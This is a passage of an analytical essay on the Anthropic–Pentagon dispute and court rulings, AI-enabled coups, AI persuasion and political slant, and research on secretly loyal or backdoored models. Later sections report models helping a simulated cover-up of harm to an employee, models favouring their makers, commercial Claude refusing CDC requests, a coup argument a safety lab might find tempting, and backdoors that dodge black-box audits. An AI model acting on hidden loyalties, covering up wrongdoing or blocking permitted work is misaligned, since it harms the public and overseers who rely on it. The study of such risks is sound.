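His most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated it in a court declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk in future updates. Anthropic had submitted evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before the Pentagon decides whether to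 install it. The government offered nothing to contradict this, and its lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. This is the best evidence for his accusation. Commanders could reasonably object to having to reach an Anthropic executive by phone during an attack. But Anthropic was offering exceptions to prohibitions that would otherwise have been absolute, and it would have had no say over any other use. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other part in operational decisions.

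The memo's third complaint concerned a real operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and before the February orders Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

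Nothing in the record suggests that the military needed Anthropic's permission to carry out the raid, and questioning a raid is very different from controlling it. Still, a supplier that questions one secret raid might well worry the people planning the next.

### Two laws and two judgments

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 27 August Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

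| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed in the defence act for 2011 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
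| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, the notice was prompt and Anthropic could contest the decision |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are void | The designation stands |

#### Lin's reasoning

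Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in months of polite emails. She thought stubborn bargaining didn't make a supplier a saboteur. She also thought the law would hardly limit an agency if it could apply the label to anyone it found too arrogant to trust.

She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for what it said. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the argument became public. Even after the designation, officials kept working with Anthropic, including on Mythos, its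 powerful new model.

The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment until he rejected the contract term. Lin replied that the two limits had also existed for years without punishment. Both points are true, and they suggest that refusal and publicity each played a part. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain a ban at agencies with no military role or an attempt to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors' civilian business.

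Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action. She also repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

#### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, started from the broader words of the 2018 law. He took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates how Claude works. Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, though he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState. Good motives made no difference because the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless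 of its reasons.

Unlike Michael's memo, this argument doesn't require a backdoor, since a model that nobody can alter after installation may still refuse an order because of how its maker trained it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". At the hearing in May, Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon's tests can't reveal everything a model will do, its ability to inspect each version before installing it only partly addresses this worry.

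The evidence that this had happened was thinner. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Both courts had evidence of one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. This shows that a model's training can hinder a government's work. But the Pentagon used a different version, and the two contractual limits on that version were promises by the user. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

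Katsas's definition is also very broad. Every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and most software makers restrict what their products do. Anthropic argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". In the majority's defence, an agency head can exclude a company that meets the definition only after determining that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if judges defer heavily on both questions, contractors have little protection.

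Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind threats like foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor, according to Law&amp;Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

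Anthropic can be a risk under one law and not the other because the two are worded differently. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth issued both designations at the same time, after the same quarrel, but Lin found that he was punishing speech and the D.C. Circuit disagreed. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds the Pentagon under the 2018 law, but Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because she explains why the punishment was so much wider than the contract. The D.C. Circuit majority didn't have to explain that, since it was reviewing only the narrower designation.

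#### After the rulings

The Pentagon can therefore still bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude, and so may contractors in their other work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before supplying the reasons for it. They had served presidents of both parties, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, though the best-known signatories, such as Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democrats.

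The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

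### Who should decide what an army may do

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the company's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces.

Rhetoric aside, this is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Amodei. If surveillance law is too weak, Congress is responsible for fixing it. An army also has to know what its equipment will do, and it can't plan well if every supplier adds its own list of forbidden missions. The objection applies just as much to a company whose limits are wise, since another company's might be foolish.

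One reply is that a seller may decline to sell. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted distribution of its products so that American states couldn't use them in executions. States had to find other drugs or methods, and several did. Pfizer made a public policy harder to carry out, but states still decided whether to have a death penalty. Amodei made a similar distinction when he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

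That offer is some evidence against Michael's charge, because a company that wanted to control the military would presumably try to make itself hard to remove. But Anthropic risked little by making the offer if it expected the Pentagon to decline.

The reply also depends on the state being able to buy elsewhere. In this case it could. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If every frontier lab had refused the same two uses, their refusal would have had almost the same effect as a law, without anyone having voted for it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they signed it as individuals, and their employers kept selling to the state.

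Finally, Congress could ban the two uses, which would make Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary, or require suppliers of military AI to permit every lawful use. Either law would be more democratic than settling the question in a private contract. Hegseth's position was less democratic than he suggested, because "all lawful uses" leaves the executive branch to decide what is lawful, often in secret, until a court or Congress intervenes. Congress has given presidents power over unwilling suppliers through the Defense Production Act. Hegseth never invoked it against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it could force a company to drop contract terms or retrain a model.

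The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but not to punish the company's unrelated business. Some conservatives agreed. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, written in the spring, called the supply-chain label "plain old bullying".

### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract mostly addressed them by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. Days later, after criticism, the company added more explicit language against domestic surveillance. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff.

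xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work before Anthropic's deadline, and Google reportedly signed on similar terms in the spring. All three companies were thus more willing than Anthropic to let the government decide which uses were acceptable.

| | Permitted uses | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Company's technical role after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All but two | Contractual prohibitions beyond existing law | None on Pentagon systems |
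| OpenAI | All lawful uses | Mostly existing law and policy, with added wording on surveillance | Runs its own safety software |
| Google and xAI | All lawful uses, reportedly | Depend mainly on existing law | Not public in detail |

OpenAI's arrangement complicates the accusation against Anthropic. OpenAI operates safety software while the Pentagon is using its model, which gives it more technical ability to interfere than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Claude Gov's monitoring software could score how risky a request looked, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Katsas's definition of "manipulate" seems to cover OpenAI's safety software too. The Pentagon nevertheless trusted OpenAI, probably because OpenAI had accepted the principle that the government decides.

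In a leaked memo to his staff on 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about it was "straight up lies". If he was right, OpenAI had given the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted. But he was describing a competitor that had just taken the Pentagon's business from Anthropic.

### Was the stand marketing?

Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote that the company was using the negotiations "for Anthropic's own public relations". Anthropic did explain its position repeatedly in public. In January Amodei published a long essay that discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he gave an interview about them to The New York Times. A company that markets itself as careful can expect to gain customers and recruits when it defies a government over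 surveillance.

Government lawyers argued that the designation had done the company no damage, citing reports from April and June that its revenue was growing rapidly. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the orders on 26 March.

What Anthropic could expect in February matters more for judging its motive. It estimated that the orders, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year stopped using Claude in its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are the company's own figures, from a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, but the government didn't dispute the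 effect on contractors.

A firm that wanted only good publicity could have got it more cheaply by signing a contract like OpenAI's and advertising the safety language. But Amodei may not have expected such an extreme response, and the loss of a $200 million contract alone would have been modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic probably meant its objections and also knew that they would help its reputation, and neither motive amounts to wanting control of the military.

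### The June restriction

In June 2026, the administration placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced models, saying their potential to bypass their own security restrictions was a national security concern. Within weeks the two sides agreed on guardrails and the government lifted the controls, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Anthropic had suspended the models for nearly three weeks.

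An export order can stop a product in the United States because American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. A company with foreign staff and millions of anonymous users can't easily limit access to the people it may legally serve. That may be why Anthropic suspended the models altogether.

In March the Pentagon objected that Claude had too many restrictions, and in June officials objected that the restrictions on the new models might not hold. These complaints aren't quite contradictory, because a state may want full access for its own army and strict limits for everyone else. But together they would mean that the government decides both what a lab must allow and what it must prevent.

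The June restriction looks more like a response to a real security concern than further retaliation. The White House also told OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government also reached an agreement with Anthropic quickly, which would have been less likely if it were trying to destroy the company. Even so, the restriction was a much greater use of power than anything Anthropic had attempted, because the government took two products away from every customer without first passing a law or going to a judge. Anthropic had refused one customer two uses of Claude.

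### Did Anthropic have a veto?

For about two years, Anthropic had a formal veto over two uses of Claude by the Pentagon. Its terms barred them whether or not they were lawful, and under the offer to consider exceptions by telephone, the company would still have made the final decision.

In practice the veto was weak. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. If it had, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but the Pentagon would still have had the old one. Elon Musk had a far stronger veto in 2022, when he refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine couldn't use the service there unless Musk turned it on, whereas the Pentagon already had a copy of Claude that it could run without asking Amodei.

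Anthropic also could not keep the veto once the Pentagon objected to it. Hegseth refused to accept the two limits, and Anthropic lost the customer. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Michael celebrated that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk. His statement does not describe a government under a company's control.

The government's power also had limits. Lin blocked the bans within a month, and the Pentagon never got Anthropic to sign. The government also seemed to need the company. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Amodei. Less than two months earlier, Trump had said the government didn't need Anthropic and would never do business with it again. Anthropic had bargaining power because officials wanted its model, and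 such power grows as a lab pulls ahead of its rivals.

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which roughly indicates how much it depended on Anthropic. During a war, six months could be a very long time to wait for a replacement. If one lab's models were years ahead of the rest, the government might have no replacement, and it would find it much harder to refuse terms that it could reject in 2026.

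## Control through the AI models themselves

If a government couldn't replace a lab's models, the lab could demand favorable terms, but its executives would still have no soldiers or officials to command. Some researchers think advanced AI could eventually do the work of both, but nobody has shown that a frontier lab is trying to gain control of a government this way.

### Why rulers need other people

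In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and commanders held back from dragging legislators out. The legislators voted against martial law that night, and four months later the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office.

People plotting to seize power usually need many others to cooperate, and each person is more likely to cooperate if the rest seem likely to. *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that loyal AI agents would remove the need for this cooperation, because they wouldn't refuse orders as soldiers can or stall as officials can. A lab with capable enough AI might not need to recruit an army like the East India Company's.

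### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, made the most detailed version of this argument for Forethought, a research group. They consider AI that beats the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. With it, they think, a small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy. The likeliest plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They identify three risk factors:

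1. Singular loyalty: an institution replaces people with AI systems that openly answer to one leader. A president might insist, for example, that military AI put his orders first, whatever the law says.
2. Secret loyalty: someone trains a hidden disposition into a model so that it serves one person's or group's interests. A lab's chief executive would be well placed to order this, especially if AI had already replaced the staff who might object. Models that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on.
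3. Exclusive access: a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. Recursive self-improvement could open such a gap.

The factors reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best models could use them to hide a model's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

In the 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson discusses both military coups and executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on his power. Singular loyalty would mostly help a president or a general. Secret loyalty and exclusive access would be more useful to a lab, because it trains the models and uses them before anyone else.

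The report ends with a story in which the head of a government project that has centralised AI development makes military AI secretly loyal to himself and takes over the United States. Nationalising the labs would not remove this danger, because somebody would still have to run them.

### Objections to the argument

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* takes the risk very seriously but gives several reasons why it might not happen. AI might never become good enough at the relevant skills. Even if it did, using AI to improve AI could bring only small gains, so that no developer stayed far ahead for long. Anyone trying to seize power would then face rivals and a government with nearly equal models.

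Voters, judges, generals and other companies would also resist a takeover, because they all stand to lose power. They would have a long time to react if armies adopted autonomous systems slowly. Their resistance seems the best reason to doubt that a lab could seize power soon, because armies still consist mostly of people. It is less reassuring if the models have a secret loyalty, because these groups wouldn't know there was anything to resist.

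Plotters might not trust the AI either, because a model that pursues its own goals could act against the person it was supposed to put in charge. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A cautious plotter would take this into account, though a reckless one might not.

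Precautions could also make matters worse. Government supervision of the labs makes a corporate takeover harder, but it could help a president who wanted the models for himself. One reader commenting on a summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* suggested that a cynical leader could use the danger as an excuse to install allies at the labs.

Another reader raised an argument for a coup that a safety-focused lab might find tempting. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, while an AI takeover would destroy all of it and has a 20% chance of happening. If a human takeover would reliably prevent an AI takeover, it would reduce the expected loss from 20% to 10%. The reply in the same discussion was that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power while most humans opposed the plan, which would make an AI takeover easier. The calculation also omits the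 chance that the coup fails and starts a war. But someone who sincerely fears AI could still conclude from this argument that seizing power was right.

### Dependence

Even without a coup, a lab would have power over a government that couldn't work without its models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 a year, and Google and xAI soon charged less than 50 cents. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would remain customers when the price went up. This is an ordinary sales tactic, but it could still leave the government dependent on them.

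Labs have made agreements with other governments as well:

- Britain signed non-binding memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The second covers possible uses in justice, defence and education. In January 2026 the government picked Anthropic to help build an assistant for job-seekers on its website, with a plan for civil servants to learn to maintain it themselves.
- Estonia set out to give about 20,000 secondary-school pupils AI tools, with OpenAI as an early partner. Iceland began a pilot that gave teachers access to Claude.
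- The United Arab Emirates agreed to host a huge data centre for OpenAI. Here the company also depends on the state, which could cut off the power.

None of these agreements gives a lab authority over a government, and most of the services are easy to replace. After President Trump's ban in February 2026, the State Department reportedly moved its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model within days. Software on the Pentagon's classified networks takes longer to replace, partly because it needs more testing. Governments can switch faster if they build their systems to accept models from several suppliers, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that they buy from more than one.

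Switching providers doesn't help when only one lab has the capability. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. Countries left off the list for this programme, called Project Glasswing, had no way to appeal. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the early access sensible but points out that a private company was choosing who could defend themselves, by its own criteria.

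That is real power over other people's security, though there is no sign that Anthropic demanded anything political in return. It also didn't last. Competitors were likely to catch up, and in June the US government stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models. A foreign ministry that relied on them would have lost access because of a decision in Washington, so for most countries, depending on an American lab also means depending on the American government.

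### Persuasion

AI companies could also try to change what voters think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest published experiments on this, run with the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations moved people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.9 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. About 40% of the effect remained a month later.

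Tailoring arguments to individuals mattered much less than many people had feared. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to shift. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved voters who opposed the candidate being promoted by around 10 points.

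These effects are large compared with those of ordinary campaigning, which Kalla and Broockman found had no effect on average in general elections. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes, which most voters won't do, and opposing campaigns can use chatbots too. Hundreds of millions of people already ask a lab's assistant for advice and don't expect it to be canvassing, which gives the lab an advantage over a campaign. A company that used this advantage would risk discovery every time a journalist or competitor tested the product. Nobody has caught a frontier lab secretly campaigning this way.

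### Political slant

A model can influence people without anyone intending it. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with models that nobody had told to persuade them. The models tended to favour Joe Biden, and his lead over Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's. They rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most slanted, although Musk had promised a neutral alternative.

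Anthropic used a different method in November 2025. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checked whether they helped both equally:

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic designed this test and used Claude to grade it, so Claude's high scores deserve some suspicion, though two competitors scored higher. The two studies disagree about xAI partly because they tested different versions of its model and measured different things. A model can help both sides equally and still sound left-wing to most Americans.

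A political slant that appears in every company's models, including those of a Trump ally, probably comes from the text and human ratings they are all trained on, so it is poor evidence of a plan. Deliberate changes by an owner are more relevant, and Musk made some openly. After he complained about Grok's politics in 2025, The New York Times tested successive versions on 41 political questions and found that by July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

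Models may also favour the companies that made them. Tech Trenches' *The Bias Lives in the Weights* describes an experiment from September 2025 in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated job candidates and products. Both gave higher ratings to options connected with their own company and its chief executive. When the researchers told a model that it came from a competitor, it favoured the competitor instead. This suggests the models had learned to favour whichever company they identified as their maker. A civil servant who asked such a model to compare AI suppliers could still get biased advice.

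### What the companies tell their models to refuse

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which addresses this danger. Its reasoning is much like that of *AI-Enabled Coups*: illegitimate rulers have needed many people's help, and Claude should refuse to help, as some of those people would have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes the key rule that Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic.

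To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, such as winning an election or building a better product, or by fraud or coercion. It should also consider whether courts, voters or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude is also under an absolute ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, which no instruction or argument is supposed to override.

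The rule has limits. It covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit *Claude's Constitution*. In the preface, the company also admits that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution. Claude may refuse to help, but it isn't supposed to deceive Anthropic or resist retraining, so an executive who controlled the training process could try to train the refusal away.

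Anthropic can also rewrite the text, and Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that it doesn't say who must approve changes. An essay in Lawfare objects that treating Claude as a good person distracts from the company that builds and sells it, which has the real power. This is a strong objection for a government deciding how far to trust Anthropic. The rule is still better than none, because a boss who had to retrain a model before misusing it would give colleagues more chances to notice.

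OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), states as red lines that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance and that humanity should control how AI is used. These red lines are mostly promises about what OpenAI will allow, whereas Anthropic explicitly tells Claude to refuse Anthropic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a promise that the company won't use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity.

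OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 but left the red lines unchanged, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The company said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

A rule like Claude's restrains a company but also gives it influence. If Claude refused to help a president arrest opposition leaders, most people would be grateful, but Claude would be judging the order by a standard that Anthropic wrote and that could be wrong. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" in the Pentagon case, a refusal that protected a country from a coup would also be a supply-chain risk.

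### Do the models refuse?

The Hoover Institution at Stanford built a test of whether AI models will help an authoritarian regime. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports results for 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. Companies clearly differ in how much their models will help a would-be dictator, and Anthropic, the safety-focused lab of these two, did well on this test.

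A high refusal rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. If every new wording of a request had an independent 9% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 61% of the time. A head of state could also easily hire an expert at getting round safeguards, and *The Dictatorship Eval*, which introduces the test, warns that a model that refuses an ordinary user may still give in to such an expert.

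The test also cannot detect whether a lab leader has altered the model, because it is run only on the public version. Researchers inside the labs often work with versions that have no safeguards, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The results are therefore much better evidence of what customers can do with Claude than of what Anthropic's leaders could do with it.

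Models also sometimes put an employer's interests above the law. Researchers at McGill University ran a simulation in which an AI agent had to choose whether to delete evidence that a company had harmed an employee. Many of the 16 models they tested helped with the cover-up. Gentic.news reported that GPT-5.2 refused and tried to get help for the victim. The study simulated a crime rather than a coup, but people plotting a coup would also want AI agents that keep quiet.

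### Searching for secret loyalties

Researchers have built secretly loyal models to find out whether anyone could detect them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open-weight models of three sizes to favour one politician in certain conversations and behave normally in all others. They tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models, without looking inside them.

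An auditor who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing using five standard methods of questioning. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method worked in about one attempt in six. Checking the training data worked better, because another AI model could pick out many of the harmful examples even when they were a small share of the data. An outside evaluator would need the developer's cooperation to check that data.

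Access to the model's internals also helps, and *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that inspecting them often reveals hidden behaviour that questioning misses. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports on eight test models with hidden goals. Readings of their internal activity typically scored a lie about the goal higher than an honest answer 91% to 94% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Some readings did little better than chance on one model, which had been trained to hide its mathematical ability. Overall, the models' own answers to a follow-up question did about as well as the readings.

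These results may not carry over to a carefully hidden loyalty. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of such inspections depends heavily on how the researchers trained the test model. Researchers have also built only narrow loyalties so far. It is unclear whether current methods could produce a model that looks for chances to help its master in every situation, the kind that would be most useful in a coup.

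Microsoft has worked on both hiding and detecting such behaviour. In February 2026 it announced a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it to check a proprietary model, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). In November Microsoft researchers showed that very small changes to a finished model could add a backdoor that normal testing may miss. AI agents could spot the changes, but reliable detection required comparing the model with the original, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

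That comparison protects a buyer against someone who tampers with a model after the lab has finished it. It wouldn't help if the lab had put the loyalty in from the start, because the original would contain it too. Similarly, the evidence that Anthropic couldn't alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it doesn't rule out a loyalty built in earlier. To check for one, an independent evaluator would have to examine the training.

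### Has anyone found one in use?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model. The nearest cases both involve xAI. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, seems to refer to this case when it mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views. xAI said that the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model could identify its maker. If so, it doesn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty, because nobody caused it on purpose.

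The other case was deliberate. In February 2025, users discovered a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction had been added to a finished model rather than trained into it, and users found it quickly because Grok would reveal its instructions when asked.

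Neither case involves a safety-focused lab, and no one has produced evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has tried to make a model secretly loyal. That is only mildly reassuring, because the available methods would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty. A leak from someone who works on training might be more likely to expose one than any outside test. But such people may see less of the process as AI models do more of the work, and by June 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

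## What lab leaders have said about power, and who can overrule them

Testing a lab's models can't easily show what its leaders want, so critics look to what those leaders have said and written. Some of these statements are much better evidence than others. People writing privately have less reason to perform for the public, though they may still perform for the recipient. Lying in sworn testimony or share filings carries legal penalties, which discourage false statements more than careful omissions. A public remark is stronger evidence if it hurts the speaker. A chief executive's praise of democracy is almost no evidence of their views, because an executive who secretly despised democracy would praise it too.

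The evidence is also lopsided. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made years of its founders' private messages public, but outsiders have seen very little of what Anthropic's leaders tell each other about power. In September 2026 Dario Amodei had a private dinner with President Trump, where they reportedly discussed AI regulation, but Lansing notes that the details never came out. OpenAI's founders may look more preoccupied with control than Anthropic's simply because the lawsuit exposed their messages.

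### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

OpenAI began partly out of fear of Google, which had bought Demis Hassabis's lab, DeepMind, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes that exchange and a 2016 email in which Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI's power. Musk also complained in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

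By summer 2017 the founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing, and therefore a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it, and in September he proposed that he would appoint four directors, while three seats would go to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. With 16 directors, he would have a quarter of the votes. However, adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept the board small and left him in charge.

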